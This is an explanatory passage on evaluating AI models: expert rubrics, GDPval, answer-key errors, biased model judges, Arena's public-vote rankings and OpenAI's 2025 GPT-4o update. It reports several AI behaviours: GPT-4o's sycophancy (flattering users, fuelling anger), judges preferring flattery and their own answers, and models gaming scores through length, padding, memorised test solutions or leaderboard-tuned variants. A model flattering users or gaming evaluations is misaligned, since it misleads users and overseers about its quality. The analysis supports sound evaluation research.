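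The researchers then tried to make a small AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict each expert's exact scores. Without any information about the expert, it matched 34% of one person's scores and 2% of another's. They next changed a small part of the model's weights to take in the expert's background, and average accuracy rose from 17.9% to 27.9%. Also adding the expert's own criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and raised it for only one. With the explained examples added as well, accuracy was again lower than with background alone for seven experts, though not exactly the same seven.

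Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the judgement is tacit. They also note that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. Another possibility is that the editing method, which was designed for inserting facts, worked poorly with a longer description. A stronger model that read the criteria might have used them better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that experts don't know their own standards. But it is a good reason for buyers to test any rubric, including those physicians write for AI developers, by checking whether someone else who follows it gives the same marks as its author.

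### More than an hour per comparison

Asking experts to compare finished work avoids the need for written criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for 44 occupations, from nurses to industrial engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation received the request and reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour.

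The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files, but graders could still recognize its own models by their frequent use of dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between experts and 66% between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5. They score a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. A tie and a win therefore count as half agreement, so the percentages are not shares of identical verdicts.

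Leaving ties aside, one can work out what 71% implies. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently recognises it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals the unrounded agreement rate, 0.708, when p is about 0.82. The same reasoning puts the automated grader's accuracy at about 0.74. If the experts share a bias, however, they can agree this often but be right much less often.

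Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Two graders voting at random would agree on 50% of pairs if the AI and the human each won half the time, but on 68% if the human won 80% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models. They attribute this to those models' work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but some of it may be due to chance agreement being higher when the human usually wins.

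### How many comparisons a choice needs

Now suppose experts truly prefer one model's work to another's 55% of the time. A fair test should have an 80% chance of detecting this and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two models are equal. The number of independent comparisons it needs is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms, the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, and the 0.05 to the difference between a 55% preference and an even split. At GDPval's rate, 780 comparisons would take one professional about 20 working weeks. Detecting a 65% preference would take only about 85 comparisons.

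The calculation assumes that the experts' votes are always correct. If one model's work is better on 55% of tasks, and experts recognise the better work 82% of the time, their votes will split about 53 to 47, and the test will need roughly 1,900 comparisons. The automated grader is less accurate and would need about 3,300, but it might still cost less than using experts, provided its errors are random.

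Evaluators also learn less from repeated votes on the same tasks than from votes on new ones. GDPval collected nearly 2,000 comparisons for each model, but they covered only 220 tasks, with nine comparisons per task. Extra graders make the verdict on each task less noisy but don't show how the model would do on other work.

Adding more comparisons does not remove a bias that the graders share. Experts in GDPval considered style and layout along with correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and excelled at appearance, while GPT-5 excelled at accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Layout is part of the job for a buyer who needs a finished slide deck, but one who will redo the slides anyway may want the more accurate model.

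Suppose one model is better on 55% of tasks by such a buyer's standard, but the graders' shared liking for a tidy layout lowers its share of the votes by 8 points, to 47%. With 800 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.8 points, and she may still hesitate. With 10,000, it is half a point, and she will be almost certain, wrongly, that the other model is better.

### When the experts' answer key is wrong

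Tests with answer keys also depend on expert judgment, because experts write the keys. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that professional developers had already screened. The auditors examined the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole set), had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit can't be used to estimate how many of the other 362 problems are faulty, because the auditors didn't choose the 138 at random.

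FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by mathematicians, was no more reliable. In June 2026 its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

If every model fails the faulty items, the ranking stays the same but the gaps narrow. With 40% of the items faulty, a real lead of 10 points becomes 6. Faulty programming tests can also change the ranking. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and a model that remembers the expected solution can pass a faulty test while a more capable one fails by writing a different solution that also works. Strong models solve most of the easy problems, so comparisons between them depend heavily on the remaining ones, where the auditors found so many faults.

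### Model judges and specialists

Because expert time is expensive, developers often use another AI model as the judge. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) compared one such judge, the now long-superseded GPT-4, with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group of experts compared answers from two other OpenAI models to 25 requests in its field.

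| Who compared the answers | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with GPT-4 told to act as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 64% | 68% |
| Psychologists | 60% | 64% |
| Laypeople, both fields | 80% | 76% |

Telling the judge to act as an expert appears to bring it a little closer to the specialists and further from laypeople. But each field had 25 requests, so a single request shifts the result by four points. The gap between specialists and laypeople is larger and appears in both fields.

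The written explanations suggest why the specialists and GPT-4 disagreed. The specialists objected to false or harmful statements that GPT-4 didn't flag, such as misleading advice about carbohydrates. GPT-4 also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm an anxious reader. The paper proposes that GPT-4 acquired lay preferences because it was trained on lay people's judgments. This would explain the pattern, but the experiment didn't test it.

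Model judges can also have biases that people lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite ordinary answers to add one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or flattery, and then rewrite the results to remove it, so both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. They chose the flattering version in about half of the flattery pairs, while the model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it in about 75% to 85%. Flattery would therefore raise a chatbot's ratings more with these judges than with its users.

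Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced such biases in reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the version with the added feature is labelled as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Judges that rank their own answers

A model judge may also have to grade its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

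A model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. Ansari and colleagues therefore compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that same answer. Both ranks can be calculated from their figures.

| Model | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank the others gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
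| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

All eight AI judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 ranked itself above its rivals 99% of the time, but the other judges also put it well ahead, so most of that lead did not come from favouring itself. By contrast, a buyer who used GPT-5.6 Sol as the only judge would see it near the top of the list, while the other seven judges placed it in the middle.

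Hiding the writers' names does little to reduce this bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed who had written each answer, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 of a place. Removing the rubric made almost no difference either. They suspect that a judge responds to a style or a kind of evidence it shares with the writer. The judge may also share the writer's gaps in knowledge. A model that has not learned that fluconazole affects warfarin will leave the warning out of its answer, and as a judge it will not detect the same omission.

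A panel of judges from different companies dilutes each judge's favouritism but does less to counter a preference they share. Among answers to the same question, one twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers adjusted for which model wrote it. Longer answers may have been more complete. Because the physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, it is not yet clear how much of this effect was bias, and the experiment can show that the judges disagree about whose answers are best but not which judge is right.

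### Writing the standard down first

One response is to give the model judge an expert standard to apply. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that sells such evaluations, does this. The company interviews senior experts about real AI answers and turns their reasoning into written rules. Other experts apply the rules to a set of answers, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those experts' labels. The first subject is how AI models report the news.

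Two experts who hadn't written the rules agreed well on what type of source an answer cited, such as scholarly or commercial, with an alpha of 0.83. Their alpha was 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral, and 0.65, just below Forum AI's own minimum of 0.67, on which way a slanted answer leaned. The AI judge matched the experts' final labels with an F1 of 0.81 for source type and 0.86 for neutrality. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the judge's labels were correct with how many of the true cases it found.

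These alphas are far above the psychiatrists'. Sorting sources into types is much easier than judging an answer to a suicidal person, but the method also helps by settling the dispute over standards before anyone starts marking. If a rule had said that an answer must state that it comes from an AI, psychiatrists A and C could have agreed on boundaries almost every time, though they would still have disagreed about the rule. When Forum AI's experts can't agree on a case, a larger group votes. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different, equally qualified panel might have produced different labels.

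They also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics for source quality. Agreement with the experts on which sources were bad, measured by kappa, was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge and 0.03 and 0.30 for the agents. The comparison was uneven because the experts' rules defined what counted as a bad source, and the agents had neither the rules nor any labelled examples. The result shows that a model can learn a panel's standard but is unlikely to arrive at it on its own.

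The correlation between the judge and the experts on the quality of sourcing in whole answers was only 0.37. For the agents, it was 0.14 and 0.16. This matters to someone choosing a product, because a judge can sort individual citations well and still be only a rough guide to which answer has better sources overall.

### Making a few expert labels go further

Most buyers can afford some expert verdicts and many cheap ones, so statisticians have looked for ways to combine the two. The oldest methods use no experts. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) traces them to a model by Dawid and Skene, which gives each voter a table of error rates, such as how often she calls a dangerous answer safe. These rates are unknown at first, so the procedure guesses the correct labels, for example by majority vote, and estimates each voter's error rates from those guesses.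 It then recalculates the labels, giving reliable voters more weight, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

This procedure handles careless voters well, because their errors don't match anyone else's, but it fails when voters share a bias. If four committee members call the reassuring warfarin answer safe and the pharmacist calls it dangerous, and the votes split this way on most questions, the procedure will rate the pharmacist as the unreliable one.

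A sample of expert labels gives the calculation something to hold on to. In the earlier illustration, the persuasive product won 64.0% approval against the plain one's 59.8%, although it was right less often. If experts measure how often the judges accept right answers (a) and wrong answers (f), the true share of right answers is

c = (approval − f) / (a − f)

If *a* is 80% for both products and *f* is 29.6% for the plain one, the formula gives the plain product (0.598 − 0.296) / (0.80 − 0.296), or 60%. The persuasive product, with *f* at 47.9%, gets 50%, which restores the correct order. But the experts have to check a sample from each product, because using a single *f* halfway between the two rates gives the plain product 51% and the persuasive one 61%, which ranks the wrong product first again.

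How much expert time this saves depends on how well the crowd tracks the truth. If experts label n answers and the crowd labels a practically unlimited number, the best simple combination is about as precise as

n / (1 − r²)

expert labels, where r is the correlation between the crowd's verdicts and the experts'. For the plain product r is about 0.50, so 100 expert labels do the work of 134. For the persuasive product r is 0.33 and they do the work of only 113. A crowd that accepted 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would make them worth nearly 280. Cheap labels thus help least on the work that laypeople can't judge, which is where expert labels are most needed.

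Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026), in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*, describe a more sophisticated method called Maven, which Meta uses to measure models in its products. Maven combines expert and crowd labels to estimate how well a model does on yes-or-no tasks. They report that its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone. A clinic could use something similar for the question of whether a drug answer is safe, though a comparison of two long reports is harder to reduce to yes or no.

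When a method corrects a crowd's judgments against those of experts, the results depend on the experts' standard. Suppose the crowd judges whether a chatbot's answer sets proper boundaries, yes or no, and a mark of 3 is a pass. Corrected against psychiatrist A, the crowd would pass nearly every answer in Jafari and colleagues' set, but corrected against psychiatrist C, it would fail more than nine in ten.

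## Rankings built from public votes

A clinic that can't pay for a panel of experts can look up a public ranking for free. The best known is run by Arena, a company that began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and went by the names Chatbot Arena and LMArena until January 2026. Anyone can type a question on its site. Two randomly chosen, unnamed models answer side by side, and the user votes for one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The company has announced that it passed 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

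### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to fit reward models. The scores account for the strength of each model's opponents, so they can be used to compare two models that voters never judged against each other.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena calculates its scores. Arena counts each win or loss twice, and each tie once as a win and once as a loss. It then multiplies the scores by 400 and shifts them so that a reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, scores 1,114. The shift doesn't affect the order, so only the gaps between scores are meaningful.

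Arena calls its scale "standard Elo-like", after the system for rating chess players. On the standard Elo scale, a gap converts into votes as follows:

expected share for A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

Huang and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would lower the share of votes that any lead implies. A lead of 105 points, for example, would mean 56.5% of the votes instead of about 65%. The table assumes the standard scale and counts a tie as half a vote for each side. Its last column uses the earlier calculation to show how many comparisons a fair test needs.

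| Gap in points | Leader's expected share | Direct votes needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 105 | 64.7% | 90 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

Arena can rank two models with fewer direct votes between them, because votes comparing each with other models also help to place them. But even with a million votes, a lead of 5 points means that users would prefer the lower-ranked model's answer almost half the time.

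### What the voters reward

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. To test the voters against correct answers, they selected mathematics questions with a definite answer, had two AI models mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which both models agreed.

In 23% of the pairs, only one of the two answers was right, and voters chose it 74% of the time. That is well above chance, though their mistakes included sums with discounts, taxes and square roots that anyone could have checked with a calculator. In another 67% of the pairs, both answers were right, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. So about 17% of all votes were for a right answer over a wrong one, while about 38% were for one right answer over another. Some of the voters in that 38% presumably preferred a clearer explanation, which is a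 real merit in a maths answer, and the rest can only have chosen by taste or chance.

Chance plays a large part in some votes. The data include over 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting, such as "hi there". The replies hardly differ, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of cases.

Surge AI judged public votes much more harshly. Its staff reread 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan holds as much as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area (117 square inches against 64). Surge sells expert labelling to AI developers, so it benefits if they stop trusting free votes. It doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes or what standard its readers applied, and it treats every disagreement as the voter's error. If only wins and losses counted, 52% disagreement would mean the voters did about as well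 as a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the 74% on maths. The cake pan example shows that voters sometimes reward plain mistakes, but the 52% figure is of little use.

### Adjusting for style

Arena accepts that presentation sways its voters. Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* concedes that a model can gain by including a lot of detail or heavy formatting, and offers "style control" as a way to separate style from content. The adjustment adds a term to the fit:

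log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + β × (style of A − style of B)

Here the scores are in the fit's own units, before Arena rescales them. Style is a feature that a program can measure, such as length, and β is how strongly that feature affects the votes, estimated from all battles together. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes twice as much and wins 60% of the votes. The plain fit puts it 70 points ahead on Arena's scale. If votes across the whole site show that doubling the length is enough by itself to win 60% of the votes, the adjusted fit attributes the lead to length and gives the two models equal scores.

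Style control can help a good deal. In the earlier selection model, halving the weight that an unlimited lay crowd gives to appearance, from 0.6 to 0.3, would raise the gain in quality from 0.69 to 1.09 standard deviations. But the fit can't separate padding from completeness, so if longer answers win partly because they leave less out, style control takes away credit that the AI model earned.

It also adjusts only for features that somebody thought to measure. LMArena later added a separate adjustment for sentiment, after noticing that newer models wrote more emotionally. The formula does not detect an invented quotation or a wrong dose stated confidently.

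### Expert prompts and expert voters

Arena also publishes a ranking called Expert. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Grok would win 50.7% of the votes against Claude on general prompts, but Claude would win about 65% on expert prompts. A buyer who saw only the general list, even with the correction for style, would think the choice hardly mattered.

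The two models are among the extreme cases. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while the others lost 9. Claude Opus 4.5 was also an exception, gaining more without the extra reasoning than with it.

This may not show experts correcting the crowd, because the voters behind the Expert ranking may not be experts. LMArena describes the ranking as the hardest prompts from "expert users", and the help page from Arena (2026) refers to prompts by "expert contributors", but neither mentions checking anyone's qualifications. For Arena's older categories, such as Hard Prompt and Creative Writing, an AI model compares each prompt with a checklist, which for Hard Prompt includes specificity, domain knowledge and technical accuracy. If Arena assigns the Expert label in the same way, the label describes the prompt and does not establish that the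 voter is an expert. The same doubt applies to Arena's rankings by occupation, which group prompts associated with a profession.

People who ask hard questions are often better able to judge the answers. Scale Labs, which runs a rival ranking, found that 61.2% of the questions medical professionals asked in their own field were highly difficult. For legal professionals, the figure was 50.7%. But a hard question can also come from someone who has no idea of the answer, such as a student who needs help with an organic chemistry problem. Arena noticed that the share of hard prompts rises during the school year, and suggested that students were pasting in homework.

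Harder questions could widen the gaps between models' scores even if the voters judged no better. Every model can return a greeting, so votes on greetings push the scores together, whereas a weak model may fail at a difficult data problem. Jung and colleagues found something like this when they sorted votes by topic, without knowing anything about the voters. None of the eight Claude models in their data ranked in the top 20 overall, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. An AI model they asked to explain those votes attributed Claude's wins to correctness and precision. The people who ask about data processing may also know more about it than other voters.

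Sorting the existing votes can't separate the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of the voter's competence, because voters judge answers to their own questions. Arena could separate them by showing the same pairs of answers to verified specialists and to ordinary users. If both groups favoured Claude on the hard prompts, the difficulty of the questions would explain most of the change. If only the specialists favoured Claude, their competence would explain most of it.

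### Checking facts by machine

In 2026 Arena added another ranking, which combines the votes with a fact-check because users rarely have time to verify an answer. Arena samples battles at random, splits each response into single claims, and excludes opinions, fiction and anything else that a web search can't settle. AI agents search the web and estimate how likely each remaining claim is to be true. Arena calibrates these estimates against a set of claims with verified labels. The response with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison, and a wider margin counts for more.

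A response without any checkable claims can't lose, because it ties with one whose claims are true on the whole and beats one whose claims are false on the whole. Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid making such claims.

The agents have checked over 2 million claims from roughly 170,000 battles. They judged 87% of the claims true in ordinary chats and 89% in chats where the models could search the web. Responses averaged five claims without web search and nearly ten with it, so a typical response with web search still contained about one false claim.

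The combined ranking gives factuality a default weight of 25% and votes the other 75%. Users have to switch it on, because the main list still uses votes alone. With more weight on factuality, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models move up or stay level, Claude and Google's Gemini models move down or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. OpenAI is the only developer whose flagship models have become more factual with each release.

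Preference and factuality have only a weak positive correlation across models. Most of the voters' favourites fall when factuality counts for more, but that alone doesn't show that voters punish accuracy, because the leaders on one of two weakly related measures will mostly be closer to average on the other. Since the correlation is weak, a buyer can learn little about a model's accuracy from its place on the main list.

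Arena's two refinements also favour different companies. In December 2025, Anthropic's models gained 22 points on average from expert prompts and OpenAI's lost 3, whereas weighting factuality more heavily helps OpenAI's models and tends to hurt Anthropic's. The two comparisons cover different generations of models, but they also measure different things, since a model can analyse a contract better than its rival and still misstate more dates.

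The fact-checker is itself automated, and Arena gives no error rate for it. Automation is a reasonable choice for claims that a search can settle, since the AI fact-checker in the Google DeepMind experiment was right more often than ordinary raters. But that fact-checker was wrong about 12% of the time, which is close to the share of claims that Arena marks as false. Arena also doesn't name the models behind its search agents, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them are checking claims made by related models.

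Averaging also gives every claim equal weight, however much it matters. The reassuring page about warfarin might contain 19 true statements about the two drugs and one false one, that the patient can take both at the usual doses. A checker that judged all 20 correctly and with certainty would give the page an average of 95%. The short answer contains two true claims, and if the checker is only 90% sure of each, the answer averages 90% and loses. A model could therefore improve its factuality score by adding easily verified background facts, much as it can win votes by adding length.

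### Entries built to win

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised for the ranking. According to Surge, this version answered "what time is it?" with bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and never gave the time. Anyone who chose Llama 4 by its rank would have been relying on the performance of a version they couldn't get. Arena acknowledged the customisation and changed its rules, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). LMArena's published policy (2025) has since limited the ranking to generally available models.

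About three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) raised a wider complaint, that Arena had let a few large developers privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best. The paper covers 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. One provider tried 27 variants before a single release. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Cohere, which took part in the research, develops its own language models and competes with the companies that benefited.

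How much such testing misleads a buyer depends on where the 100 points come from. A score based on 2,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 8 points, so luck alone would make the best of ten identical variants look about 12 points better than it is. The remaining 88 or so would have to reflect real differences in how much voters like the variants. More votes would confirm those differences, whether they come from better answers or from more appealing ones.

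Arena's first defence was that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Willison objected that a developer can release whichever variant scored highest and quietly withdraw the others. LMArena also said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as fresh votes arrive. That is true of the 12 points that came from luck, but it doesn't address the other 88.

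Arena also promised to state publicly that every developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models. If a developer tested more than ten variants at once, Arena said it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Testing exactly ten, as in the simulation, would not trigger the label. Arena has a commercial interest in these rules because it sells evaluation services to the developers it ranks.

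Opening private tests to all developers makes the contest between companies fairer. But it could leave buyers worse off, because more developers will choose which models to release based on what Arena's voters like.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote moves the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly.

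| Ranking | Who judged | Votes deleted to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Two versions of GPT-4 held the first two places in the main ranking. The second-place version had lost one battle to the model in 43rd place and another to the model in 45th, and removing those two losses moved it into first place. Such upsets lower a model's score more than ordinary losses do, because the downward pull of a loss is proportional to the model's predicted probability of winning. That probability is 0.95 for a model predicted to win 95% of the time, compared with 0.5 for a model facing an equal.

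In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, senior researcher Tamara Broderick warns against assuming that a model whose lead depends on two or three votes will keep outperforming its rivals in use. She suggests that those votes might come from someone who misclicked or wasn't paying attention.

That warning is fair, but the two-vote figure makes the ranking sound less stable than it is. Those two votes were selected for their effect on the result, and losing two at random would almost never change it. The top two models were also practically tied, so removing two votes was enough to reverse their order. By the same method, deleting 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changes the top team. Arena already publishes confidence intervals and the range of ranks each model might hold. These help, but Huang and colleagues found cases in which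 a model whose range put it alone in first place still lost that place after a few votes were deleted.

The suggested reasons for MT-bench's greater sturdiness are its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. Evidence for the first reason is weak, since the benchmark was also fairly sturdy when an AI model did the judging. MT-bench also compared only six models, and a wide gap between the first and second would make the ranking sturdy too.

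Deliberate interference is a more practical threat. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings. Other work showed that an attacker can often identify which model wrote an unnamed answer and vote accordingly. Even a ranking that resisted all of this could be wrong about quality, because removing a few voters would not remove a bias that most voters share.

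### What public votes measure well

The alternative to Arena is often a fixed set of exam questions, which has faults that public votes mostly avoid. A developer can train a model on a published test, by accident or on purpose, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified found. Arena's users write new questions every day, although they also repeat some. A question asking how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" occurred 205 times in Jung and colleagues' data. Unlike most exam questions, Arena's also come from people who want something from the model.

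In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through, which brought its votes closer to ordinary use. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes have counted since 12 May and come with longer, harder prompts and more coding. They also brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrects for both as it does for style. It could find these biases because it knows the position and developer of every model, but it has no such record of which answers were true.

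For many tasks, though, pleasing the user is much of what the buyer wants. Someone choosing a model to write birthday verses or keep a lonely person company has good reason to consider which answers people enjoy. A preliminary paper by the economist Caoui also finds that voters perceive higher quality in models that do better on standard tests, and that voters' tastes differ mostly over style. If that holds up, public votes provide information about general ability, but they also reflect preferences that a buyer may not share.

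The users who vote are still an unrepresentative sample. About 30% of the prompts concern programming and software, so the overall ranking leans toward what developers want from a model. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the topics they care about and see a new ranking. The order can change considerably. For example, the ranking for data processing has a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. Ten practitioners tried the tool and found it helped them question the overall ranking.

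A publisher could use such a tool to give all the weight to fiction and none to code, and get a ranking close to its purpose. The clinic could restrict the votes to medical questions, but the ranking would still measure which answers about drugs the public prefers, not whether they are accurate.

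## How developers decide which version to release

The companies behind the models on Arena's list run their own tests before each release and see results that voters don't. Outsiders learn about those tests mainly from the companies' posts, which can be detailed but are selective, and which outsiders can seldom check. Admissions of failure are more useful than reports of success, because a company has little reason to invent a mistake. In spring 2025, OpenAI published two accounts of a mistaken update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

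### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company built its April update. Engineers test many small changes to a model separately, then combine them into one candidate. The April candidate included changes to how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

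Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

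Before the release, the company had this evidence:

| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| User trials (A/B tests) | Thumbs, side-by-side choices, usage | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had none | None |

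Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because a few testers had doubts. They released it, and OpenAI says they did so because users in the trials responded positively.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) provides an outside check on this account. It draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the trials preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off.

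OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, the company had a clearer warning than its own account suggests.

The rollout ended on Friday 25 April, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback was another choice between competence and manner. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the updates the chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, and that the company kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding.

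OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some models early, and to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for stopping a release. It also promised to act on testers' judgement even when user trials look good. Outsiders can't tell how firmly it has kept to this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

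### A few testers against many users

A larger trial would probably not have helped OpenAI, because the users in the trial shared a preference for agreeable answers. The small models in the earlier experiments had also learned to win approval without becoming more correct.

The testers, though, were designers who knew OpenAI's written standard for how its models should behave, and they noticed a departure from it. Their success doesn't show that experts generally judge better than users, that these testers could have spotted a wrong drug dose, or that a pharmacist would have noticed the flattery.

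We also know about the testers' doubts only because the release went wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers object to 9 of those and to 27 of the 90 good ones. Three in four objections would then be false alarms. Stopping the release every time testers object might still be worth it, but nobody outside the company knows the real numbers.

Users' complaints exposed the problem with OpenAI's update within days, but that doesn't mean the public simply disagreed with the testers. The people who complained may have noticed something in longer use that a trial of single answers missed, or they may have been unusual. OpenAI published no figure for how many users disliked the update, and most may have continued to enjoy it. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. Someone who asked seriously might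 enjoy that answer, but would probably value it less after learning that the model praised nearly everything.

### Turning doctors' knowledge into a score

Testers who chat with a model can't cover all the subjects people ask about. For health, OpenAI has instead asked doctors to write down what a good answer contains. The result is HealthBench (2025), which 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to build, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival test, reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

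A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is

score = points for all criteria met / points available for the desirable ones

For the warfarin question, a doctor might give one point for each of ten useful facts and deduct three for approving the usual doses. A long, reassuring answer that contains nine of the facts and the dangerous advice scores (9 − 3)/10, or 60%. A short, correct answer with five of the facts scores 50%. If the deduction were ten points, the long answer would score −10%. So the rubric ranks the two answers correctly only if the doctor foresees the mistake and deducts enough for it.

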